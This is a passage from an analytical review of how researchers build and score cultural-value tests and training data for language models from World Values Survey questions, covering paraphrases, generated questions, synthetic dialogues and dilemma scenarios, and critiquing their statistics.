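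That figure is hard to believe as a measure of the gap between "forbid" and "not allow". The reported chi-squared statistic, 3,088.7 for 6,292 answers, is possible only if the two groups' answers differed by about 65 percentage points or more, which is three times the largest estimate of Rugg's gap. The calculation may have compared how many people said "yes" to each question. Somebody who supports free speech says "yes" to allowing a speech and "no" to forbidding it, so consistent views would produce a huge difference. Rugg's results fit this explanation. Comparing his "yes" answers gives an effect of about 0.62, close to the 0.65 listed for his study, while comparing "not allow" with "forbid" gives about 0.45. If this explanation is right, the replication can't show how large the asymmetry is today, or whether it still exists.

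### Wording effects that differ between countries

Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Lack of replication or generalization?*. They used random samples of the general population in eleven countries, with 23,370 respondents. They tested another of Schuman and Presser's questions, which asks whether a person who opposes all churches and religion should be allowed to make a speech in the respondent's town. Half the respondents judged whether the person should be "allowed to speak", and the other half whether he should be "allowed the freedom to speak". The extra words add no information, and a generator might well insert them for variety.

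Mentioning freedom raised approval of the speech by 2.8 percentage points in the United States, 3.5 in Canada, 4.1 in the Netherlands, 5.8 in Taiwan, and 4.3 and 8.0 in two separate German samples. It had no significant effect in Britain, France, Denmark, Iceland, Norway or Sweden.

Silber and colleagues think the explanation is cultural. In the eight countries for which they had European data on personal values, the effect was larger where people attached more importance to being free. In a more playful test, they sorted all eleven countries by whether the national anthem mentions freedom. The effect averaged 3.8 points in the countries where it does and 0.2 points in the others. Eight or eleven countries are few for this kind of analysis. The translations also differed, which might account for some of the pattern. The Danish and Norwegian versions, for instance, referred to using freedom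 of expression.

A wording effect that varies by country is worse for these tests than a uniform one. If a rewording raised agreement by five points everywhere, comparisons between countries would still hold. But if a researcher used the "freedom" wording with answers to the original one, the answer key could be wrong by up to 8 points for Germany and almost exactly right for Britain. A model that imitated both populations perfectly would then appear more accurate for Britain. The error would also be related to how much a culture values freedom, which is what the test is meant to measure.

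These effects are small, however, and the countries mostly kept their order. Their average approval under the two wordings correlated at 0.90. Such rewording should therefore affect a score that only ranks countries less than one that compares percentages. Approval was also at least 79% everywhere before the word "freedom" was added, which left little room for it to rise. The effects might be larger on a more divisive question.

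Some changes of wording make little or no difference to people's answers. American campaigners for legal cannabis avoid the word "marijuana" because they believe it puts people off. Mikos and Kam (2019), in *Has the "M" word been framed?*, tested this belief with 1,600 adults and found that 50.1% supported legalising "marijuana" and 50.3% supported legalising "cannabis". With about 400 people per version, they could have missed a difference of a few points. They also cite earlier findings that Americans support "assistance to the poor" far more than "welfare", but respond the same way to "estate tax" and "death tax".

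Strong support was 34.3% when the question used "cannabis" and 26.0% when it used "marijuana", although the average opinion did not differ significantly. An answer key that records only the share in favour would not show this difference.

Neither a dictionary nor the intuition of professional campaigners seems to be a reliable guide to which synonyms will leave people's answers unchanged. The direct solution is to survey people with each variant, but detecting a shift of five percentage points with reasonable certainty takes nearly 1,600 respondents per wording when opinion is evenly divided. That is more than the World Values Survey interviews in most countries, and nobody is likely to pay to test ten variants of each of 50 questions in nine cultures this way.

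### Paraphrases used only for testing

AlKhamissi and colleagues, who compared models with Egyptian and American respondents, also had a model reword survey questions. They asked ChatGPT for four versions of each of their 30 questions, put every version to each model for every simulated respondent, and scored the most common of five replies. Here too, the variants' answers are those recorded for the original questions, because the Egyptians and Americans had heard the survey's own wording. But the study used the variants only to test models, and any disagreement between the four versions stayed visible.

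They measured this disagreement with a consistency score. If m of the N versions of a question received the most common answer, the score is:

consistency = (m − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

With four versions, the score is 1 if all the answers agree, 0.67 if three agree and 0 if all four differ. GPT-3.5 scored 0.84 in English and 0.81 in Arabic. The four-model average was 0.74 in English and 0.73 in Arabic, so on average a little over three of the four versions received the same answer.

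CultureLLM's training raises this kind of score because the model learns to give one answer to all ten wordings of a seed. That is desirable if the aim is a model with stable opinions, but less so if the aim is to imitate a population, since real people react to wording. Low consistency isn't necessarily realistic either. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models don't reproduce how people's answers shift when a question changes.

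Their paraphrases also drifted from the original questions. They didn't have the exact wording that interviewers used, so they gave ChatGPT a short description of each question and its answer options. Sometimes it turned an option into the question. One version reads "Are you uncertain whether immigration in your country increases the crime rate?" Another asks whether it is "hard to say" that immigration increases the risk of terrorism. The survey also asks people to name groups they would not like as neighbours, and records each group as mentioned or not mentioned. For this item, ChatGPT produced a question about whether neighbours of a different race are "not mentioned in your neighborhood".

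The paper prints one randomly chosen version of each of the 31 questions, and at least four of these have changed meaning in a similar way. The models saw the original answer options below each question, so they may often have guessed the intended meaning. But a model that took the crime question literally, and agreed that it is uncertain whether immigration increases crime, would have been counted as agreeing that it does.

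## Generating new questions from survey examples

Unlike paraphrases, new questions can take a test or a training set beyond the opinions in its seeds. But no respondent has heard these questions, which raises the problem of where to get the answers. Of the two best-known methods, both from 2024, CultureSPA has the model answer on behalf of each country, while CulturePark keeps the survey's answers and has models invent the reasons behind them.

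### How CultureSPA writes questions

Xu and colleagues wanted to train a model on many cultures without collecting new data about them. They had noticed that Llama 3 aligned more closely with the survey when a prompt named a country, with its average score rising from 62.29 to 66.22 out of 100. They concluded that the model already contained some knowledge about these countries and that training could bring it out.

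A small version of Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, writes the new questions. In the prompt, the model is told that it is a social scientist on the World Values Survey team and must write one new question on a given topic. The prompt includes five example questions on that topic, three from the survey and two that the model wrote earlier, and the new question must be "clearly different" from them. Each new question joins the pool from which later examples are drawn.

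Xu and colleagues repeated this until each of 13 topics had 1,000 questions, 13,000 in all. This evens out the survey's unequal topics, but each of the six economic seeds has to support about 167 new questions, compared with about 20 for each of the 49 seeds on social capital and trust. Six seeds form only 20 sets of three, so the generator must have received each set about 50 times.

A filter then removed 153 questions that were duplicates, had answer options that didn't fit the question, or had inconsistently formatted options, leaving 12,847. In a separate check, GPT-4o rated 88.5% of 260 generated questions as coherent, complete and on topic. At that rate, nearly 1,500 of the remaining questions have some fault, about ten times as many as the filter removed. Most of the faulty questions in the sample had strayed from their topic. The check didn't test whether questions differ from the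 survey's own or make sense to people in every country.

### What the new questions ask

The appendix to the paper prints ten questions that passed the filter. Eight of them are new questions, and two come close to repeating something the survey already covers:

| Topic | What the generated question asks | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Social values | Willingness to learn the customs of someone from another culture | New |
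| Happiness | How often joy and fulfilment come before work or money | New |
| Trust and membership | Whether the decisions of one's organisations match one's values | New |
| Economic values | Importance of workplace technology increasing income inequality | New |
| Corruption | Whether officials commonly use their position for personal gain | Near-paraphrase |
| Migration | Whether governments should put integrating migrant workers or preserving their identity first | New |
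| Security | Whether the government should invest more in cybersecurity | New |
| Religion | Relying on one's own moral compass, religion or community in moral dilemmas | New |
| Ethics | Whether people have a moral duty to reduce their carbon footprint | New |
| Political participation | Satisfaction with citizens' opportunities to take part in decisions | Near-paraphrase |

Survey respondents rate corruption in their country from none to abundant and report how much say the political system gives people like them. The two near-paraphrases use different wording and scales but measure much the same opinions.

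Some of the new questions are poor. The economic question asks how important it is "to you" that technology leads to more inequality, which only makes sense to a person who wants more inequality. Somebody who hates inequality and somebody who never thinks about it could both answer "not important at all". The carbon footprint question has the sort of error the filter was supposed to catch. As printed, "strongly disagree" has no number and the numbering starts at "somewhat disagree". The model has to reply with a number, so it can't choose "strongly disagree".

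Ten examples chosen by the researchers can't show how many of the 12,847 questions are really new. Judging by their numbering, each was among the first four questions written on its topic. They are weak evidence about the later questions, which the generator wrote after hundreds of rounds of taking its own earlier questions as input.

### Answers that nobody gave

Llama 3 then answered every question once as "a real person with your own set of values" and 18 more times under a role-play prompt, each time as a person from a different country. Xu and colleagues kept a question for a country only if the role-played answer differed from the answer without a country. For example, if the model chose option 1 by default and option 3 as a Kenyan, the question and option 3 became a training example for Kenya.

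Of the 231,246 combinations of question and country (12,847 questions × 18 countries), 62,127 (27%) passed this test. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a joint Llama 3 model on all 62,127, with the country named in each prompt. They also trained a separate model for each country, but these scored slightly worse on average (66.75, compared with 67.29 for the joint model).

Llama 3 generated the training answers for Kenya, and no Kenyan answered any of these questions. Training makes the model express its existing picture of Kenya more consistently. CultureLLM uses answers from real people, but they were responding to a different wording. CultureSPA's answers at least respond to the questions they are paired with, but there is no human evidence that they are right.

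Answers changed most often for African and Asian countries and least often for the United States, so the countries furthest from the model's default views supply the most training examples. The model's picture of these countries is also probably the least reliable, because a model trained mainly on English text is likely to have learned less about Ethiopia or Zimbabwe than about Canada.

### The scores

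Xu and colleagues tested the trained model on the original 260 survey questions, using the real majority answers as the answer key. They tried four prompts. The basic one names the country. The "cross-culture" one also tells the model to think about three similar countries and three different ones before it answers. The other two add five similar survey questions with the country's real answers. Xu and colleagues also trained a second model on 77,086 examples collected with the cross-culture prompt.

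| Prompt used in the test | Untrained | CultureSPA | CultureSPA, cross-culture version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 66.22 | 67.29 | 68.01 |
| Cross-culture | 67.50 | 67.77 | 67.65 |
| Basic, with real answers | 67.33 | 68.45 | 68.26 |
| Cross-culture, with real answers | 67.66 | 69.11 | 68.96 |

Training raised the score in every row, but only slightly. The gains were 1.07 and 1.79 points with the basic prompt and ranged from 0.15 to 1.45 with the other prompts. Naming the country had added 3.93 points. If every question had four options, the rise from 66.22 to 67.29 would shrink the typical miss from 1.01 to 0.98 points on the answer scale. Each score is an average of three runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so the smallest gains may be noise. With the basic prompt, 14 of the 18 countries improved. Kenya gained the most, at 2.6 points, and the other four countries,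 Ethiopia, Germany, China and New Zealand, scored lower than before.

An untrained model with the cross-culture prompt scored 67.50, higher than the trained model with the basic prompt. But the cross-culture prompt may contain some survey data. The paper lists the similar countries without explaining how the researchers chose them, and Ukraine comes first for Kenya, Ethiopia, India and Thailand. Few people would choose Ukraine for all four from general knowledge. The list probably came from comparing the countries' survey answers, and if so, the prompt gives the model some information about the correct answers.

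The 2025 version of the paper adds a second model, Mistral 7B, which improved much more, from 61.7 to 65.6. Its largest gains were for Britain (58.0 to 67.1) and Germany (61.9 to 70.6), which are not among the neglected cultures the method was meant to help. Perhaps Mistral was bad at answering as a survey respondent, and the training mostly fixed that.

When Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 13 survey questions, one per topic, instead of 260, and kept the amount of training data the same, the score was 67.28 instead of 67.29. Quadrupling the data raised it only to 67.53. The content of the survey questions therefore seems to have mattered very little, and the topic names and Llama 3's existing knowledge probably contributed most to the result. This means that researchers with few seed questions can still use the procedure, but also that calling such data "based on the World Values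 Survey" gives them more authority than they deserve.

### Knowledge or stereotype

CultureSPA assumes that an answer which changes when the prompt names a country reflects something true about that country. For example, Llama 3 might answer the generated question about moral dilemmas by choosing its own moral compass by default, but religious teachings when prompted to answer as a Nigerian. It may have learned this from surveys and Nigerians' own writing, or from outsiders' articles that mention religion whenever they mention Nigeria. The changed answer would be the same in both cases, and only asking Nigerians could settle which it is. Some answers may also change merely because the wording of the prompt did.

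Keeping only the changed answers also distorts the overall picture of a country. If a model calls family very important both by default and when answering as a Kenyan, it is right about Kenya, but the procedure would discard the example. The model gave the same answer with and without the country in 73% of cases. The training data leaves out all of these, so it shows Kenya differing from the model's default on every question.

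Xu and colleagues acknowledge that role-play draws out biased as well as accurate knowledge. They argue that the bias lies mainly in the answers that stay the same, because these reflect views built into the model regardless of country. To test this, they trained on equal numbers of changed, unchanged and randomly chosen answers. The unchanged answers improved results for a few countries, such as Canada and Britain, but clearly worsened them for the African and Asian countries. Random answers improved results for all countries, and changed answers improved them most.

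This is decent evidence that the changes point in the right direction more often than not. It also shows that the gains don't come only from practice with the survey format, since the unchanged answers gave the same practice. But the unchanged answers are by definition the model's defaults, so training on them could pull every country towards the default, even if every answer were correct. So the experiment can't separate accurate knowledge of Kenya from a general push away from Western answers.

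Another result counts against the idea that the method produces only caricatures. Xu and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of countries is in the real survey and in the model's answers. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.87 before training and 0.92 after training with the cross-culture version, so the model's answers more accurately reflected which countries resemble each other. Still, a stereotype can get the direction of a difference right but exaggerate its size, and a score based on majority answers will often miss the exaggeration.

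### CulturePark's dialogues

Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) tried to get more varied data in *CulturePark* while keeping the human answers. They criticise the paraphrases in CultureLLM, which Li had also led, for lacking diversity. CulturePark instead turns each seed into a conversation between two characters, both played by GPT-3.5. One is always Lily, an English-speaking woman. The other represents one of eight cultures, which the researchers again define mostly by language. For example, Abdul represents Arabic culture and Javier represents Spanish culture.

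The seeds come from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. There are 4,100 of them, from 250 for Chinese culture to 650 for Bengali. The procedure has four steps:

1. The prompt gives the characters a survey question and the recorded answer of the second character's culture. Everything that character says has to agree with this answer.
2. The characters discuss the question over several turns. Some prompts push them to bring up related customs or further reasons, and others let them chat freely.
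3. GPT-4 extracts the opinions about the target culture and compares each with the seed's answer. It keeps those that follow from the answer, drops irrelevant ones, and rewrites contradictory ones before checking them again.
4. A program groups similar opinions and keeps one from each group at random.

This leaves 41,000 training samples, ten for each seed. In the paper's worked example, the seed is the statement about making one's parents proud, and the recorded Arabic answer is "strongly agree". Abdul talks about duty and honour, and Lily replies that personal fulfilment should come first. One resulting sample reads "Strongly agree. I equate my parents' happiness and satisfaction to my own success." Another gives respect and love for one's elders as the reason.

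The question in these samples is still the seed question, although Li and colleagues say the method also creates new questions. The survey recorded how far respondents agreed with the statement, but not why. The first two words of each sample are therefore based on respondents' answers, and GPT-3.5 made up the explanation that follows.

Tying the conversation to the recorded answer prevents some errors. Without this rule, Abdul contradicted the survey on whether children suffer when their mother works for pay, a statement for which the Arabic key is "strongly agree". But GPT-4's filter only checks whether a reason is compatible with the answer, so an invented reason passes as easily as a common one, and the paper doesn't report any check of the reasons by people from the eight cultures. The filter also removes minority views. If a third of a country's respondents disagree with a statement,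 a character who shares their view contradicts the seed, and GPT-4 will rewrite the character's opinion.

### How well CulturePark did

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-3.5 for each culture. Most of their tests were about detecting hate speech, spam and similar content in 41 datasets, where the fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 in five of the eight cultures. They also measured what each stage contributed in four cultures. The figures are F1 scores, which combine how many offensive posts a model catches with how many of its alarms are correct:

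| Training data | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Extracted opinions | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
| With GPT-4's filter | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
| With similar opinions removed | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

Most of the improvement in the first three columns comes from the raw opinions, with smaller gains from the filter. The dialogues also seem to add something, because when the researchers instead asked GPT-4 for ten reasons to support each survey answer, the resulting data worked less well in all three cultures they tried. They adjusted the length of training for each culture "to find the better performance", from two passes through the data for Korean to twelve for Arabic. If they judged performance on the test sets, the scores are somewhat too high.

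Detecting spam says little about values, so the second test used Hofstede's 24 questions. The researchers turned the models' answers into six dimension scores and measured the distance to Hofstede's published scores. Power distance, for instance, is:

35 × (Q7 − Q2) + 25 × (Q20 − Q23) + C

Here Q7 is the average answer to question 7, and C is a constant that researchers may choose to align their results with Hofstede's older data. The fine-tuned models came much closer than GPT-4. However, the paper doesn't list the constants, and a suitable C can move any single score exactly onto its target. The comparison is fair only if all the models shared the same constants and nobody chose them to suit one model.

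In the third test, 24 people aged 22 to 25 learned about a culture by chatting with either a CulturePark model or GPT-4, then answered Hofstede's questionnaire as an exam. The CulturePark group came closer to the published scores, with an average distance of 176 compared with 216 for the GPT-4 group, and rated the experience 4.33 out of 5, compared with 3. However, only two people per culture used each model. Participants also followed a discussion outline that covered the exam almost item by item, including whether people hesitate to disagree with their boss and whether it's bad to have two bosses. Since they could more or less ask the model for the answers, the study mostly repeats the second test, with a person relaying what the model said.

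Other researchers have since compared these methods on different material, with mixed results. *AlignCultura* (2026), which rates whether responses are helpful, harmless and honest, reports averages of 49.0% for CulturePark and 47.7% for CultureLLM. In *C-Mining* (2026), CultureSPA, which writes new questions, scored 30.18% on CulturalBench-Hard, a difficult test of cultural details, while CultureLLM, which paraphrases existing ones, scored 38.99%. The difference in method may not explain this gap, because the test is about knowledge more than values and CultureSPA originally used a different base model from CultureLLM.

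### Newer sources of answers

Later pipelines are designed to get answers without relying on a model's impression of a country. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) does this by leaving countries out. It starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and hedonism. It creates 594 descriptions of how a person might live by one of these values, and uses them both as survey questions and as training data. The aim is to make a model favour a chosen value, which doesn't require knowing how Kenyans, for example, would answer. The paper tests the result on held-out questions and then on behaviour outside the survey format. To use this method to test cultural values, someone would still have to say which values each country favours.

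Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, take that information from a different survey. The Global Preferences Survey scores countries on six traits: trust, risk taking, patience, altruism, and the tendencies to return favours and to punish unfairness. Language models wrote 658 short situations, each with one reply meant to express more of a trait and one meant to express less. All countries share the same situations and replies. A simple rule then decides which reply counts as right:

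- If the country's score on the trait is zero or above, the model should prefer the "more" reply.
- If the score is below zero, it should prefer the "less" reply.

The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 for each country with direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of the preferred reply in a pair relative to the other. For each pair, training minimises −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is how much the preferred reply's log probability has risen relative to the other's since training began. The function σ maps βΔ to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly that value responds to Δ.

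Unlike CultureSPA, this procedure never asks the generator to imagine a Mexican, so the generator's stereotypes of Mexico can't get into the labels. But the human information is very coarse, because the rule ignores how far a score is from zero. Countries with the same six signs get identical training data. The United States is at or above zero on all six traits and Mexico is below zero on all six, so the Mexican model learns to prefer exactly the replies that the American one learns to reject, which is an unrealistic contrast between the two countries.

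The test used 23 World Values Survey questions, 16 countries and prompts that didn't name the country. On the nine trust questions, every model trained for a high-trust country scored above every model trained for a low-trust one, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the countries' trust scores in the Global Preferences Survey. The models had therefore generalized to questions they had never seen. It remained unclear whether their answers matched those of people in these countries, and whether the two surveys agree about trust there. If they don't, a model that learned the Global Preferences Survey perfectly might still fail to match the World Values Survey. Results for the other traits were mixed. This is unsurprising for patience, since the closest survey questions are about the importance of work and satisfaction with one's finances.

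The more expensive solution is to ask people. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants fill in Hofstede's questionnaire and a 21-item one based on Schwartz's values before they start annotating data. Some items check that participants are paying attention, and others check that their answers to related questions are consistent. Anyone who fails has to fill in the questionnaire again. Researchers can then link each annotation to the annotator's values, which is impossible when an invented person supplies the answer.

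## Turning survey questions into situations

CultureSPA's new questions still look like survey questions, so a model can respond to them as it does to surveys, including by declining to answer. Scenarios are meant to avoid this, but their added details can change what a question measures. All three 2026 studies described here have this problem to some degree.

### Forced choices

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into 600 short dilemmas with two options each. The prompt listed a low and a high answer to each question. For abortion, for example, low meant never justifiable and high meant justifiable. The high answers all lie toward the secular-rational or self-expression end of the map. Each dilemma had to show a character in a realistic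 conflict, choosing between the low value and the high one.

Each request produced 60 dilemmas, two for every combination of the ten questions and three settings (family, workplace and law). The researchers picked 600 by hand from a larger pool, an average of 20 per combination, keeping dilemmas that clearly forced a choice on the intended value and dropping near-duplicates. They used half of the 600 to develop a method for steering models toward a country's values and the other half as the test set.

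The paper's main example turns a question about the importance of religion into a workplace vote. A company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support the plan (option A), which counts as the secular choice, or oppose it (option B).

The model doesn't write a reply. A program reads the logits for the letters A and B, which are the raw scores a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities. With z for a logit, the score is:

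P = e^(z of the high option) ÷ (e^(z of the high option) + e^(z of the low option))

Suppose the logit is 2 for supporting the new holidays and 1 for opposing them. Then P = 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. A P of 1 would mean that the model always chooses the secular option, and a P of 0 that it never does. Because models may choose one letter more often regardless of the option it labels, the program randomly assigns which option is A.

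Dang, Kieu and Masud then average these scores and rescale the average to the range of the original survey question. *Inglehart's values* quotes the question about God with a scale from 10 (very important) to 1 (not at all important), so an average of 0.73 would become 10 − 9 × 0.73, or about 3.4.

This last step treats certainty about a choice as strength of conviction. A churchgoer who rates the importance of God at 7 might be completely certain she supports elective holidays. A model that chose them with equal certainty would get a P near 1, and so a score close to 1 out of 10 for the importance of God. This could help explain why all three models in the study, small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, looked more secular and more self-expressive in the dilemmas than in the survey questions. The researchers think the dilemmas reveal preferences that direct questions don't.

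The dilemmas also seem to solve the problem of refusals, but the 2026 study can't show how much they contributed because it changed the way of reading answers at the same time. When the researchers put the survey questions to the models directly and told them to answer as a person from a named country, Llama refused 10% of them, and 30% when given a detailed description of the person. Qwen answered everything, but 40% of its answers stayed at 5 or 6 out of 10 whatever the country. For the dilemmas, the researchers read the logits for A and B, which gives a number even when the model would have declined in writing. Durmus and colleagues had already read probabilities from ordinary survey questions in much the same way.

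A vote on holidays can also have little to do with faith. A Hindu at an American company might support elective holidays because she could then take Diwali off, while an atheist might oppose them because he likes having the same days off as his family. It is also unclear which survey question seeded the example. In *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Dang and Masud (2026) used the same example but named the importance of God as the seed. The World Values Survey asks about God and religion separately, on scales of different lengths.

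### Checking the dilemmas

A woman from India, a man from Vietnam and the language model Claude Opus 4.7 checked the 300 test dilemmas. A dilemma passed if it fitted its topic, favoured neither option and was realistic. By majority vote, 296 passed (98.7%). The four that failed were all on the traditional to secular-rational axis, where the raters mainly disputed whether dilemmas about religion were neutral.

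But measures of agreement that correct for chance were close to zero. One of them is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. The two humans gave the same verdict on 87.3% of the dilemmas. Because each of them passed more than 90%, they would have agreed on about 88% even if they had picked their rejections at random. Kappa is therefore (0.873 − 0.880) ÷ (1 − 0.880), or −0.06.

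Dang, Kieu and Masud attribute the low kappa to the "kappa paradox", in which kappa stays low despite high agreement because nearly every item gets the same verdict. They rely on the pass rate instead. They are right that a low kappa doesn't show that the dilemmas are bad, since raters who make occasional mistakes on 300 good dilemmas would also produce a low kappa. But it does mean that the raters didn't agree on which dilemmas were faulty. The published figures imply that the two human raters rejected 38 dilemmas in total, with no overlap.

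A dilemma fails the majority vote only if two raters reject it. Opus rejected 27. If all three raters had chosen their rejections at random, about four dilemmas would have been rejected twice, which matches the actual number. The majority vote therefore makes the dilemmas look better than the individual ratings do. Sixty-one dilemmas, or one in five, were rejected by at least one rater. The more useful result is that each rater alone passed at least 91%.

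### Asking people both versions

Raters can judge whether a dilemma is about religion, but not whether religious people answer it differently from others. To find out, the researchers recruited 65 Vietnamese participants online, who each answered the ten survey questions and 30 dilemmas, three for each question. Nobody tested the variants in CultureLLM or CultureSPA this way.

The researchers ran two tests for each construct. The first is a rank correlation between a person's survey answer and an "alignment count" from 0 to 3, based on the person's choices in the three dilemmas. The second, a logistic regression, tests whether the survey answer predicts the choice in each dilemma. The p-values in the table are corrected for testing ten constructs, and those below 0.05 count as significant.

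| Construct | Rank correlation | p for the correlation | p for the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65 | below 0.001 | 0.836 |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 | below 0.001 | 0.897 |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Autonomy (raising children) | 0.41 | 0.002 | 0.633 |
| Happiness | 0.20 | 0.191 | 0.632 |
| Signing petitions | 0.13 | 0.436 | 0.534 |
| National pride | 0.12 | 0.436 | 0.633 |
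| Abortion | 0.07 | 0.580 | 0.001 |
| Aims of the country | −0.11 | 0.436 | 0.838 |
| Trust | −0.30 | 0.034 | 0.534 |

Six of the ten constructs are significant on at least one test, but only homosexuality is significant on both. With 65 people, a correlation below about 0.24 can't reach significance even without the correction, so the study could have missed weak relationships for happiness, petitions or national pride.

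The paper counts trust among the six constructs that passed and doesn't comment on its negative correlation. In the generator's prompt, the high answer is that most people can be trusted. Taken at face value, the correlation means that people who gave this answer in the survey were more likely to choose the cautious option in the dilemmas. A coding mistake could also explain it. The World Values Survey codes trust as 1 and caution as 2, so using these codes unchanged would reverse the sign. But the paper describes its survey scores as "directional", which suggests that the researchers made all the scales run in the same direction. They probably did so for the question about God, where the survey's scale also runs against the prompt's, since that correlation is strongly positive. So either they overlooked trust or the dilemmas about trust don't work as intended. If the dilemmas are at fault,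 only five constructs passed.

The size of the disagreement between the two tests is also strange. A correlation of 0.65 is very strong for this kind of data, yet the regression found no sign that people's answers about God predicted their choices. This may be because the alignment count records how often a person's choices matched their own survey answer, rather than how often they chose the high option. If all 65 people chose the secular option in all three dilemmas about God, secular people would have three matches and religious people none. This would produce a nearly perfect correlation even though the survey answers did not predict their choices.

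This would also explain the opposite result for abortion. If survey answers predict choices, people on both sides have many matches, and the correlation can be close to zero. The negative figure for trust would then mean only that most people chose the cautious options. If the count works this way, the regression is the only valid test, and only two constructs, homosexuality and abortion, passed it. Problems in fitting the regression might also explain the disagreement, so settling the matter requires the individual answers.

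### What the dilemmas measure instead

Dang, Kieu and Masud explain three of the failures by a change of construct. Their dilemmas had replaced the survey's question with a related but different one:

| Construct | What the survey asks | What the dilemmas ask |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | How happy you are | Whether to put happiness before duty |
| National pride | How proud you are of your nationality | Whether to favour nationalism or cosmopolitanism |
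| Aims of the country | What the country should put first | What to choose in your own life |

The generator's instructions made some of this unavoidable. They required a choice between the low and high values of each question, which for happiness were "not very happy" and "very happy". Choosing between these isn't a dilemma, so the generator had to weigh happiness against something else, and it used duty. But a miserable person may well believe in putting happiness first, so this choice doesn't measure how happy someone is. Questions about whether something is justifiable are easier to convert because they already call for a judgement, and both constructs that passed the regression are based on such questions.

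Trust is difficult for a similar reason. The survey question is about what other people are like, while a dilemma requires a decision about a particular person or risk. The researchers also concede that in legal and workplace dilemmas, the law or company policy may determine the answer regardless of anyone's values.

The study concludes that the failed dilemmas capture the broader values behind the map instead of the literal questions. This is possible, and comparing people's choices with their positions on the map's two axes could test it. But the study uses the original questions' weights to place the dilemma scores on the map. A model that chooses duty over happiness therefore counts as unhappy and moves toward countries where many people say they are unhappy. The study then uses the distance between these positions and the countries' own to measure how well country prompts and steering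 work.

### Asking Claude for advice

Pourdavood tested Claude Sonnet on 55 divisive survey questions in two forms. In the first, Claude answered each question five times, with instructions to select the option that best represented its view. In the second, a user asked for advice on a problem that raised the same issue, with one request per question. Pourdavood sent each request 13 times, once without a country and once for each of 12 countries, and collected 715 replies. The country versions included a line saying, for example, that the user was writing from Egypt.

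Claude declined to answer the direct form 14.9% of the time with the instruction and 44.4% without it, often on questions about religion or about which groups it would object to as neighbours. For the 33 questions it answered under both conditions, the answers were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. The instruction therefore seems to affect whether Claude gives an opinion more than which opinion it gives, although this can't be checked for the questions it refused.

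Because the replies gave advice without choosing a survey option, a separate instance of Claude coded the position each one implied on the original survey scale. On whether divorce is justifiable, for example, it chose a number from 1 to 10. The result could then be compared with a country's average answer to the same question. As a check, a human coded 40 of the replies and agreed closely with the model (weighted kappa of 0.93). Pourdavood points out that the human and the model share a Western perspective, so a Nigerian or Bangladeshi coder might have read the replies differently.

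Claude also labelled the style of the advice. Of the replies, 61.4% presented several perspectives but leaned toward one, 29.8% gave a clear recommendation, 5.3% weighed both sides equally, and 3.5% deferred to the user's culture. Advice was directive in 80% of replies on gender and family but in only 13% of those on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia.

Naming a country made little difference to the coded positions. Pourdavood compared the replies with survey data for 11 of the countries, which gave 545 combinations of question and country. The position stayed the same in 407 of them (75%), moved toward the country's average in 83 and moved away from it in 55. The average effect for each country was close to zero, but this may be partly because the questions' scales run in different directions. The most permissive answer is 10 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, but 1 on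 whether homosexual couples are as good parents as others. Unless Pourdavood first aligned the scales, shifts toward more conservative advice on both questions would partly cancel out in the average.

The coded number also mixes Claude's values with its judgement of the user's circumstances. Suppose a gay man in Nigeria asks whether to come out to his colleagues. Nigerian law punishes gay sex with prison, so an adviser who sees nothing wrong with homosexuality may still recommend silence. A coder scoring this advice on the survey's scale might give it a lower number than the same adviser's reply to a gay man in Sweden. The difference would look like a move toward Nigerian values, but it would come from concern for the man's safety.

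Pourdavood's material could show how much an answer changes when a question becomes a request for advice, but the paper doesn't compare the two forms question by question. Such a comparison would need to account for the scoring, because the coder never gave the advice more than 9 on a ten-point scale, while Claude's direct answers included several 10s. Claude would therefore seem slightly more moderate as an adviser even if its position were the same.

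### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, used fewer and longer situations. There are ten, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career six months after the wedding. The study put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under four conditions:

- in English, without a country, treated as the American baseline
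- in the main language of one of nine other countries, without naming the country
- in that language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
- in English, with the same sentence

This makes 28 versions of each dilemma and a total of 840 replies from the three models. Two other language models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, rated every reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the study averaged their ratings. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.575, so they often rated the same reply differently.

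To compare advice with public opinion, Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to one survey question and rescaled the country's average answer to run from 1 to 5. The country's figure is then subtracted from the rating:

misalignment = rating of the advice − rescaled survey average

A positive result is supposed to mean that the advice is more individualist than the country. The average was +0.76. Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85, and Japan had the only negative one, at −0.43. The study concludes that the models' advice promotes Western individualism in most of the world but reflects an outdated picture of Japan as group-minded.

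These conclusions depend on survey questions that mostly don't match the dilemmas. The questionnaire of the World Values Survey shows what the numbered questions really ask:

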